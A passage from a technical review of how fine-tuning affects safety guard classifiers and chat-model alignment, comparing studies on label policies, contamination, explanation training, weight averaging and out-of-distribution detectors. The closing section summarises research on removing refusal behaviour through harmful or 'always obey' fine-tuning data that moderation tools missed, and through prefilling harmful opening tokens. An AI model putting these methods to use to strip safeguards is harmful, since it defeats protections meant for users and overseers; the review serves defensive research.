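| Mean of all seven prompt tests | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Both columns use the same verdicts from the same model, but changing how one category counts raises F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis. Class balance probably explains some of this, since extra flags lower precision more when few prompts are toxic, but the datasets also seem to label borderline prompts differently. On average, neither setting is better. The report's headline average of 90.0% uses the better setting for each test, which an operator couldn't choose without labels.

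A disagreement about labels can also look like worse ranking. Suppose a guard learns a strict policy perfectly, giving every text that breaks it a high score and every other text a low one. A more lenient dataset labels some of the high-scoring texts as safe. If these make up 20% of its safe texts, the guard's AUROC on that dataset is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, because it can't separate those texts from the unsafe ones. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, even though the guard makes no mistakes under the policy it learned.

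This complicates the comparison between Alderete and colleagues' small classifiers and the larger prompted model. The classifiers did better on Aegis and worse elsewhere, as we'd expect if they had learned a definition of "unsafe" specific to Aegis. But different definitions can't explain why capital letters lowered every classifier's accuracy on Aegis, since the labels stayed the same. Nor can they explain the results of the refusal test, where the harmful part of each answer didn't change.

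Some datasets can help show why a tuned guard does worse than its base model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses ASSEBench, a set of records of AI agents' actions, each with one human label under a strict rule and another under a lenient rule. The paper treats a record as ambiguous if the two labels differ. If a tuned guard ranked only the ambiguous records worse than its base model did, the labelling policy would be the likely cause. If it also ranked the clear records worse, the guard would have lost some of its ability to recognise harm.

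### A lost level of severity

The format of the labels can remove a distinction that a guard already makes. In *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, the description of a released LoRA adapter, Jha reports the effect of tuning the smallest Qwen3Guard on 11,272 examples labeled only safe or unsafe, using a test set of 2,275 items.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.6% |
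| "Safe" verdicts | 1,290 | 1,191 |
| "Unsafe" verdicts | 863 | 1,084 |
| "Controversial" verdicts | 122 | 0 |

By the usual measures, this is a clear improvement. The tuned guard caught 117 items that the original had got wrong, and got 19 wrong that the original had caught. Renaming "controversial" verdicts doesn't fully explain the gain, because the published counts fit only if the first column already treats those verdicts as flags. But after tuning, the guard never answered "controversial".

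This follows from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5, "controversial" 0.3 and "safe" 0.2. If the label is "unsafe", the gradients on the three logits are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. If the label is "safe", they are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.8. In both cases, a training step lowers the logit of "controversial", and without examples labelled "controversial", no step raises it.

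Jha trained three adapters, one on all the layers LoRA usually adapts, one on only the attention layers and one on only the feed-forward layers. All three lost the category, so the choice of layers wasn't the cause. The attention-only adapter had nearly twice the original's false positive rate.

The loss is serious for an operator who counts "controversial" texts as safe, because that setting would no longer have any effect. In the larger Qwen3Guard, it raised F1 on ToxicChat by 14 points. A second threshold on the unsafe score could restore the middle category if the score still places borderline texts between safe and unsafe ones. Jha's figures cover only the written verdicts, so they don't show whether it does.

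### Class balance and repeated prompts

The proportion of unsafe examples in the training data also affects which texts a guard labels unsafe. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, starting from an even split, made their model change some borderline verdicts from unsafe to safe. They used this effect to create the "controversial" label. They trained pairs of models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and gave the label to texts on which the two disagreed. So the category that Jha's adapters lost consists largely of texts whose verdict depends on the balance of safe and unsafe training examples.

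Suppose that only the proportion of unsafe prompts changes between training and use, from π_train to π_new, and that the guard is well calibrated on its training data. Its log-odds will then be too high by a constant:

log(π_train / (1 − π_train)) − log(π_new / (1 − π_new))

For Aegis 2.0, with 59.1% unsafe prompts in training and 52.8% in Alderete and colleagues' cleaned test set, the formula gives a difference of 0.26, so the guard would overstate the odds by a small factor of 1.3. On ToxicChat, where 7.3% of prompts are toxic, the factor would be 18. The guard would give a ToxicChat prompt with a 10% chance of being toxic a probability of 67%, and an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would block it. But a constant error like this can't explain the classifiers' lower AUROC.

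The excess of unsafe prompts comes from a second Aegis 2.0 training file, whose 5,000 rows pair unsafe prompts with synthetic refusals. This file appears to be part of the same addition of safe answers that may have protected guards from the refusal shortcut. For a guard that is given only the prompts, without the refusals, the file just repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts from the main file and raises the unsafe share from 50.7% to 59.1%.

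Repetition also gives these prompts more weight in the loss, so it could change the ranking, which a simple change in class balance would not. Alderete and colleagues suggest that the repeated prompts may have contributed to over-flagging, but they trained all their classifiers on the files as published, so they have no comparison without the repeats.

Their audit also found conflicting labels. In the 29,095 training rows, 165 prompts appear with both labels. Of the 219 test rows that repeat a training prompt, 34 have a different label from the one in training.

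This overlap would hardly have raised the test score, because some of the repeated rows have conflicting labels in the training and test sets. A guard that memorized every training label would get at most 185 of the 219 repeated rows right, or 84.5%, which is about the same as the best classifier's balanced accuracy on the cleaned test set (84.6%). Removing the repeated rows was still the right choice, since memorized answers normally inflate a test score and it's impossible to know in advance how many labels will conflict.

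### Public benchmarks and new prompts

Overlap is harder to detect when a developer doesn't publish the training data. A guard may have trained on the same public benchmarks that others later use to test it, a problem known as contamination. Two papers present a large drop in performance from familiar to new prompts as possible evidence of contamination.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. All nine guards with separate results for the two sets did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

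The two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts, which affects these drops. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything will look much better on the public set. We can use Young's totals to estimate what share of the harmful prompts each guard caught. The estimates below are ranges because a guard could have classified anywhere from none to all of the 10 harmless new prompts correctly.

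| | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Harmful prompts caught, public (%) | Harmful prompts caught, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

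Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the shortage of harmless prompts in the new set. Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts, so their drops reflect worse detection.

The smaller Granite Guardian, which Young singles out for having the smallest drop, flagged about a third of harmless prompts and caught only half of the harmful ones. Its steady results therefore don't show that it is a good guard.

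The new prompts were also harder than the public ones, so the drop doesn't show that Qwen3Guard had memorised the public prompts. A typical public prompt is an outright request for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The new prompts hide their purpose behind a business or research setting. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. A guard that had never seen either prompt would probably have more trouble recognising the second as an attack.

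Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. The vendor's question could be honest, and one group of ten prompts covers borderline policy cases. A guard with a different policy could reasonably label some of these safe. Young acknowledges that the drop could come from a change in the type of prompt, and that the results don't prove contamination.

The second paper, *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), reports an even larger drop. A detector with 184 million parameters from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 of 1.0 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but 0.0 on 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation, because the language model may have reproduced well-known attacks in the first set.

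A change of task explains the result better. The detector is designed to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to override an AI system's instructions. The 50 prompts included such attacks, but the harmful half of the second set consists of plain requests for harmful content. The detector could let nearly all of those requests through and still be working as designed.

The F1 of zero also overstates the failure. It means the detector caught none of the harmful requests at the threshold used. Its AUROC on the same prompts was 0.60, which is poor but better than chance. Zero can't be the best F1 across all thresholds, as the paper presents it, because half of the 200 prompts are harmful and a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67.

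A researcher would need new prompts that match the public ones in topic, directness, length and labelling rules to isolate memorisation. A guard should do about equally well on both sets if it has learned to recognise harm, but worse on the new one if it has memorised the public prompts. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same guard, one with the benchmark's prompts in its training data and one without. The difference between their benchmark scores would show how much contamination had raised the score.

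## Training choices that preserve performance on unseen data

A label of "unsafe" doesn't show which part of a prompt is harmful, so a guard can learn to predict the label from a shortcut. One remedy is to train the guard to explain its verdicts as well. Developers can also limit how far the weights move, broaden the training data, select finished models differently, or add a second detector after training. Some of the most careful evidence from actual guards supports training on written explanations. Several methods that adjust the weights work well on image classifiers, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on a safety classifier.

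### Writing a reason after the verdict

Alderete and colleagues had Ministral 3 8B write one sentence about each of the 29,095 Aegis training prompts. They gave the model each prompt with its human label and instructed it to describe the specific request without repeating the label. For a harmless question about traffic, it wrote that the user wanted local traffic information to plan a trip. They then trained their 400-million-parameter decoder to write the verdict followed by this sentence.

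An operator can stop the guard after the verdict word, so nearly all the extra cost is in training.

| Decoder that generates its verdict (%) | LoRA, verdict only | LoRA, with reason | Full fine-tuning, verdict only | Full fine-tuning, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, Aegis | 78.7 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Balanced accuracy, Aegis in capital letters | 62.3 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
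| Balanced accuracy, WildJailbreak | 55.7 | 69.0 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Balanced accuracy, ToxicChat | 76.8 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 86.3 |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | 66.0 | 29.1 | 45.7 | 34.2 |
| Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught | 81.8 | 88.4 | 73.9 | 93.0 |

The gains on unseen data are much larger than those on Aegis. Over-flagging varies a lot between seeds, but the 95% interval for the LoRA decoder's improvement is 24 to 50 points. With full fine-tuning, the drop from 45.7% to 34.2% is too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

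These decoders output only a word, so they have no AUROC. Still, a shifted threshold can't fully explain the LoRA result. The decoder trained with reasons catches more toxic prompts while flagging fewer than half as many harmless ones, and a stricter threshold can't raise recall. The argument is approximate because the figures are averages over seeds, but the gap is wide.

The remedy is only partial. The prompted 8-billion-parameter model flags 2.6% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and scores about 9 points higher on WildJailbreak.

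### Why the sentence helps

Alderete and colleagues tested what the LoRA decoder gained from the sentences by replacing them. In one test, they put the same sentence, of average length, after every verdict. In the others, they reassigned real reasons to the wrong prompts, either among prompts with the same label or regardless of label.

| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy, Aegis (%) | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged (%) |
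|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| Another prompt's reason, any label | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| Another prompt's reason, same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 29.1 |

The fixed sentence didn't raise accuracy, so a longer target isn't enough to improve it. Reasons taken from other prompts kept 42% to 60% of the gain in accuracy and, by the figures in the table, 59% to 69% of the reduction in over-flagging. This is surprising, because a reason written for one prompt can't teach the decoder what is wrong with a different prompt.

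The decoder learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which that sentence contributed almost nothing to the training loss. The decoder couldn't predict the reassigned reasons, so they kept contributing until the end. Having to produce varied text may keep the weights from specialising entirely in two label words, but no experiment has tested this. The accuracy comparisons are also close, and the substitutes ran on a later version of the code. An undetected shift of less than half a point between versions could change the outcome of some comparisons.

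Part of the gain from writing reasons may be due to a poorly chosen learning rate. When Alderete and colleagues retrained the verdict-only LoRA decoder at half its original learning rate, its accuracy on Aegis rose to 80.4%, which cut the advantage of writing reasons from 4.0 points to 2.3. They didn't retrain the decoder that writes reasons, which might also have improved. The check measured accuracy on Aegis, so it doesn't show how much a better learning rate would have reduced over-flagging.

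Ma and colleagues had already concluded in 2023, from tuning the Baichuan models, that training on explanations limits overfitting even if the deployed model outputs only a category. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain and classify each text without seeing the human label, which they used only to check the result. They withheld the label because they feared that a model shown the answer would invent a justification for it. Alderete and colleagues did show the model the answer, and the explanations it produced still helped.

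### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards, such as GuardReasoner, write their reasoning before the verdict, so the operator waits longer for it. With a reason of 34 tokens, the average in Alderete and colleagues' training data, such a guard would generate about 35 tokens to deliver a verdict, compared with one token for a guard that gives the verdict first.

Reasoning first can also damage the ranking by pushing nearly every score to 0 or 1, as in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*.

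Direct evidence on whether explanations should come before or after the label comes from outside safety. Alderete and colleagues cite an experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) in which small models learned more when the explanation came after the label, for every model and dataset tested. A fair test for guard models would be to train two copies of the same base model on the same explanations, placed before the label for one and after it for the other, and compare how often each wrongly flags safe prompts it hasn't seen.

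### Limiting changes to the weights

If fine-tuning distorts features because the new head starts out wrong, a developer can first train only the head, with the other weights frozen, and then train all the weights together. In the two-input example above, the first stage alone reaches the correct answer, so the second changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested head-first training on their image datasets. Its accuracy averaged 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 85.1% and 59.3% for ordinary full fine-tuning. The method adds only a short training stage. There seems to be no published test of it on a safety classifier, though any guard with a new classification head could use it. The benefit may be smaller for a guard that answers with a verdict word, because its output layer is already trained.

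Another method averages the weights after training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combine the base and tuned models as

θ = (1 − α)θ_base + αθ_tuned

where θ stands for all the weights and α runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the tuned one). On five variants of the ImageNet image dataset, this raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and it also improved accuracy on ImageNet itself.

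In the two-input example, α = 0.4 gives a violence weight b1 of 1.10, so the fraud prompt again ranks above the slightly less harmful violent prompt.

To average a LoRA guard's weights with its base model's, a developer only has to multiply the adapter's update by α, the tuned model's share of the average. Averaging the tuned weights, W + (scale)BA, with the base weights, W, gives W + α(scale)BA. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than the tuned one.

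Averaging the base and fine-tuned weights makes sense only if the base model can already classify, because averaging a trained classification head with a random one would be pointless. Wortsman and colleagues started from an image model that could label pictures without further training. For safety classification, the nearest equivalents are a prompted chat model and an existing guard. Published results for averaged guards on unseen safety data also seem to be missing, although a developer could test several values of the mixing weight α in an afternoon.

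A penalty can have a similar effect during training. The developer adds a term to the loss that grows with the distance from the base weights:

L_total = L + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_base‖²

Each training step then pulls every weight back toward its starting value, in proportion to how far it has moved. A larger λ preserves more of the base model but slows learning of the new task. A new head should be exempt because its starting values aren't worth preserving. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* uses a version that protects important weights more strongly, but applies it to guards tuned on unrelated data.

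LoRA also restricts the change to the weights, but Alderete and colleagues' LoRA encoder and decoder ranked prompts less accurately than the fully fine-tuned versions on all three unseen datasets with safety labels. The learning rate may have been part of the reason. In a later search on Aegis validation data, a quarter of the original rate raised the LoRA encoder's balanced accuracy from 83.6% to 86.9%, while the accuracy of full fine-tuning barely changed. The search didn't include unseen data.

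An experiment with frozen layers comes closest to a weight-level test on a guard. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish guard with 124 million parameters that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested it on Gadzi Język, an unseen set of 520 adversarial Polish prompts. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, was 63.3% with the first four of the encoder's 12 layers frozen, 59.5% with all of them frozen, and 58.1% with none frozen.

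That order is consistent with the view that freezing part of the model preserves useful features, but differences of a few points mean little on this test. It has only four vulgar prompts and 18 sexual ones, and each of those categories counts for a fifth of the score. For the finished guard, the 95% interval on two-thirds of the set ran from 49% to 80%.

### Probes as an alternative

Training a probe on frozen features leaves the base model's weights unchanged. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained four probes on the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They compared the probes with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, both of which take text as input.

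On new answers written by the 32-billion-parameter model, the probes had AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982, against 0.995 and 0.996 for the two text-based guards. Guan and colleagues set every threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on calibration data, but on the test data the probes flagged 10% to 19% of safe answers, while the text-based guards flagged about 6%.

The probes' main advantage is that they need little extra computation, because they can reuse the hidden states that the chat model computes anyway. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many additional operations as one of the probes. Only an operator who runs the chat model and can read its hidden states can use probes this way.

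The experiment doesn't clearly test unfamiliar harm, so it can't show that freezing preserves performance on such harm. The probes trained on XSTest were much worse at ranking OR-Bench prompts than familiar ones, which suggests that freezing may not.

### Replaying old data and adding new sources

When developers tune an existing guard for a new kind of harm, they can use replay, which means mixing in examples of the old kinds. Errors on those examples then raise the training loss, which pushes the guard to keep its earlier ability. Replay requires storing the old data and training on it again.

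In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3Guard models of three sizes on five groups of harms, one group after another. The models got worse at naming the specific violations across the whole set. A system with a separate small guard for each group and a router, a model that decides which guards should examine an input, held up better. Each time they added a guard, Mo and colleagues retrained the router on 20% of the data from all the groups so far.

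The alternative used both separate guards and replay, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. A single guard that also received the 20% sample would show the effect of replay alone.

When Pham and colleagues tuned Qwen3Guard on agent logs, they also included the same 1,000 cases as ordinary prompts and answers, which in effect served as replay. The guard's F1 on ordinary tests barely changed, but they didn't test how leaving out the ordinary examples would have affected it.

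New sources of training data can help a guard detect harms it hasn't seen, but only to a limited extent. In one test, Feng and colleagues trained seven guards, each with one of MOOD's unseen kinds of failure added to its training data. Some of these guards also improved on other kinds, though often because those resembled the added one. For example, training on one form of deception about tools helped with the other.

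To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, they then trained guards on six of the seven kinds and tested each guard on the kind left out. They compared its recall with the share of failures that at least one of the six single-addition guards caught. If variety itself helps a guard generalize, the guard trained on all six kinds should catch more failures than the six single-addition guards combined.

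It did so clearly for hidden tool calls and scheming, but on most of the other kinds the two results were similar. The comparison is slightly biased against varied data, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, which makes it easier for one of them to catch a failure. Even so, a developer can't rely on varied data to cover the next unfamiliar harm.

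Data that imitates the expected traffic can have a larger effect. Górski and colleagues added 1,294 synthetic prompts written as commands to a chatbot, about 5% of their training set. Leaving out all the synthetic data lowered macro F1 on Gadzi Język from 63.3% to 47.2%. But they chose that style because Gadzi Język uses it, so the prompts made the training data more like the test. Adding such prompts is a good way to prepare for a known change in traffic, though this result is weak evidence that it helps with unknown changes.

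### Contrastive training

Pham and colleagues went further than varying the format. They also trained the guard to represent different versions of the same case similarly. Suppose z_i is a normalised summary of the hidden states for version i of a case, and P(i) is the set of other versions with the same label. The contrastive loss for that version is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ]

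The sum in the denominator covers the other examples in the batch, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes nearby examples from distant ones. The loss falls when versions of the same case move closer together and farther from other cases. If a request to leak data appears both as a prompt and in an agent's log, the guard has to learn what the two versions share, because the log's layout doesn't help match them.

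The contrastive loss alone accounts for the full method's lead over ordinary classification training on the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, where the average F1 scores are 69% and 56%. Pham and colleagues emphasise a larger drop of 20.5 points when they remove this loss from the full method. But the remaining method still includes their calibration loss, which lowers F1 when the contrastive loss is absent, so 13 points is a better estimate of the contrastive loss's effect.

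The method needs several versions of every case, most of them written by a language model. It addresses new formats and policies, but Pham and colleagues don't claim it helps with new kinds of harm.

### Separate experts

Mo and colleagues also tested their router system on data from unseen sources. In this system, a larger Qwen3Guard model routes inputs among five small Qwen3Guard models, each tuned on one group of harms, and can also declare an input safe. They combined nine safety datasets under one set of 15 categories and relabelled them, using three language models and human judges for the disputed cases. They kept ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation out of training.

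| | F1 on unsafe items, familiar sources (%) | F1 on unsafe items, unseen sources (%) | F1 for naming the violation, unseen sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| One tuned Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| One tuned ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 44.3 |
| One tuned Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| 8B router with five experts | 91.5 | 66.3 | 53.0 |

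On unseen sources, the router system does far better than a single tuned Qwen3Guard, but it is hardly better than a single tuned Llama Guard 3 at separating safe from unsafe content. Its advantage is clearer when identifying the type of violation.

The gain over Qwen3Guard may come more from the router than from the experts. The system can flag only what the router passes on, so the router itself must detect most of the unsafe prompts. Like the single guard, the router is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B, but it was trained to output five broad groups rather than all 15 categories. This simpler output may have preserved more of the base model's ability.

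The single fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 of 36.9% may also be a sign of damage from on-task tuning. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the untuned model an F1 of 69% to 83% on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, depending on how one counts "controversial" texts. Mo and colleagues changed the labels, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and a shifted threshold could explain part of the drop. But the gap is large enough that they should have included the untuned model in their comparison on the unseen sources.

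### Choosing among finished guards

A developer who trains several guards usually keeps the one with the best validation score. Górski and colleagues found a case where this would have selected the guard that performed worst on unseen prompts. They compared their standard recipe with two common variants, one that gave extra weight to rare categories and one that averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using a single summary token.

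| Training recipe | Macro F1, validation data (%) | Macro F1, Gadzi Język (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.11 | 69.9 |
| Extra weight for rare categories | 91.36 | 65.6 |
| Averaging over all tokens | 91.38 | 60.6 |

The two rankings are exactly reversed, and Górski and colleagues conclude that performance on familiar data trades off against performance on unseen data, but the evidence for this is weak. The validation scores differ by less than 0.3 points, so a new random seed could change the order. They had also selected the standard guard partly for its score on Gadzi Język, which gives it an advantage there.

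The differences are smaller on other data. On four public Polish tests, the standard recipe beat the one with extra weights by 0.4 to 5.1 points on three and lost by 1.6 points on the fourth. It is safer to conclude that the recipes' validation scores were too similar to show which was most robust.

Familiar data can be too easy to show whether a classifier generalises better. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences reached 86.8% on the validation data, only about 4 points below the neural guard, which suggests that the score mostly reflects vocabulary.

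It would be better to hold out two entire sources, one for choosing the model and one for the final test. If the same source serves both purposes, the chosen model's score will be too high. Holding out two sources leaves less data for training, and the chosen model may still fail on a third source.

Górski and colleagues also used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the guard already gets right:

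L = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is the probability of the correct label. With γ = 1.5, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 3% of its ordinary loss, while one at p = 0.5 keeps 35%. They suspect that high values of γ make a guard underconfident on unseen data. In an earlier version of their guard, the average probability for self-harm prompts fell from 0.81 on validation data to 0.27 on Gadzi Język, although AUROC was still 0.94. For crime prompts, the average probability fell from 0.83 to 0.19 and AUROC was only 0.72, so the guard's ranking was also weak.

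When training switched from focal loss back to ordinary cross-entropy, macro F1 fell from 63.3% to 50.5%. However, 8 of those 12.8 points came from vulgarity, where F1 fell from 40% to zero and was measured on only four prompts. These results don't establish whether focal loss helps or hurts on unseen data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deployed guard can also have a partner that checks whether an input resembles the training data. Feng and colleagues tested two such detectors on MOOD. The first is the distance from safe training conversations mentioned above, calculated from a conversation's hidden state h as the Mahalanobis distance:

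D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

μ is the average hidden state of the safe conversations and Σ describes how they vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The second detector is a language model tuned on the safe conversations. It measures perplexity, which is high when the model finds the words of a conversation hard to predict.

They multiplied each detector's score by a weight and added the result to the guard's score. They used the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so failures on unseen data didn't influence the choice. They again set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

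| | Average recall (%) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili samples | 44.8 | 7.6 |

These averages include familiar failures. On the seven unseen kinds alone, using both detectors raises average recall from 31% to 39%. Much of this gain comes from jailbreaks, where recall rises from 46% to 70%. The guard with both detectors still catches less than 3% of the conversations with insecure code, hidden tool calls or false claims about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few suspicious words in a tool call hardly affect it.

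The Mahalanobis detector can't distinguish unfamiliar conversations from harmful ones, as the Swahili results show. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to its reference data cut the false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues report this fix only for the Mahalanobis detector, not for the combination of both. It also requires somebody to notice the problem and collect samples, and other languages or unusual topics could each need their own.

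The distance takes little compute because it reuses the guard's activations, while perplexity requires a second model. Adding either one can take less compute than using a bigger guard. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Five guards with different random seeds could not replace a detector, because their scores were so similar that taking the highest one gave an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard.

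Some inputs are unfamiliar to a guard model only because familiar words have been altered, and ordinary software can reverse the changes before the guard classifies them. Górski and colleagues replaced lookalike letters, rejoined words that had been spaced out, and removed repeated characters. Across six types of alteration, this raised average macro F1 from 40.5% to 47.3%, close to the 49.6% on the original prompts. They wrote both the alterations and the repairs, so a determined attacker would probably be harder to defend against.

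### When to keep the base model and move its threshold

If the base model already ranks unseen prompts well, choosing a new threshold is safer than fine-tuning because it can't damage the ranking. It can also improve performance considerably. Sójka, an existing Polish guard that Górski and colleagues used for comparison, had a macro F1 of 61.9% on Gadzi Język with its default threshold. After they fitted a threshold for each category on 187 of the prompts, Sójka scored 78.2% on the other 333. Their own guard scored 71.2% with the same kind of fitting, but the difference was within the margin of error.

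The examples used to set a threshold need to include harmless text. The Gadzi Język dataset has almost none, and 505 of its 520 prompts involve crime. When Górski and colleagues fitted temperatures and thresholds on it, their guard's macro F1 rose to 69.9%, but the guard flagged every safe text in another dataset as crime. The fitted crime threshold corresponded to a probability of about one in seven million on the original scale. Refitting the same guard on balanced data reduced false alarms to 5.5% of safe texts, but lowered macro F1 on Gadzi Język to 49.6%.

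They credit temperature scaling with much of the first result, because adjusting thresholds alone had reached only 60.3%. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it probably helped only by bringing extreme thresholds within the range they searched.

A developer deciding whether to tune should start with a few hundred labelled examples from the intended traffic, safe and unsafe, and calculate the base model's AUROC from its logits. If the model ranks unsafe examples above safe ones well, the safe examples are enough to set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate, though only roughly. With 500 safe examples, a threshold meant to flag 1% of safe prompts depends on about five of them, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

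Fine-tuning is worth the risk when the base model is poor at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones, as a raw pretrained model usually is, or when it can't handle the format. A very low F1, such as the untuned Qwen3Guard's 4% on one of Pham and colleagues' benchmarks, doesn't prove that the model has either problem, because the threshold may be badly set.

Cost can also justify tuning, since a small guard is much cheaper to run than a large prompted model. An operator can use the small guard for clear cases and send the rest to the larger model. How well this works depends on the guard's calibration. In a test of such a scheme on the three unfamiliar benchmarks, Pham and colleagues' full guard handled 73% to 78% of cases without the larger model. When trained without the calibration loss, it handled only 34% to 42%, though with a higher F1 on those cases.

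## How fine-tuning erodes the alignment of chat models

Fine-tuning can also make the chat model that a guard monitors less safe. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually by showing them good answers and then rewarding the answers people prefer. Later training on other data can remove this tendency to refuse, even if the model keeps most of its knowledge. Researchers measure the loss by giving the model a list of harmful requests and calculating the share it answers. They often call this share the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking the model.

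### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning eroded the alignment of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They wrote a test set, now called HEx-PHI, of 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

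They fine-tuned the models on harmful, identity-shifting and benign data. The harmful data paired harmful requests with answers that comply. A hundred such examples raised the harmfulness rate on unseen requests from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama 2. The identity-shifting data contained nothing harmful, but trained the models to play an assistant that always obeys. It raised the rate from zero to as much as 87% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% for Llama 2, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged it.

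The benign data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection about images. These results came from one pass of fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Harmfulness rate (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
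| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Benign data did much less damage than harmful data, but a developer with no bad intentions could cause this damage without noticing. The damage was also uneven, with models complying more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

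### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusals usually open with a stock phrase. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its responses to HEx-PHI. They argue that safety training changes little beyond these opening words. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

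p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) · p(rest | request, first token)

A model can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely by lowering only the first factor.

The pretrained Llama 2 model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when they gave the chat version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases. The two versions' predictions for harmful answers also differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

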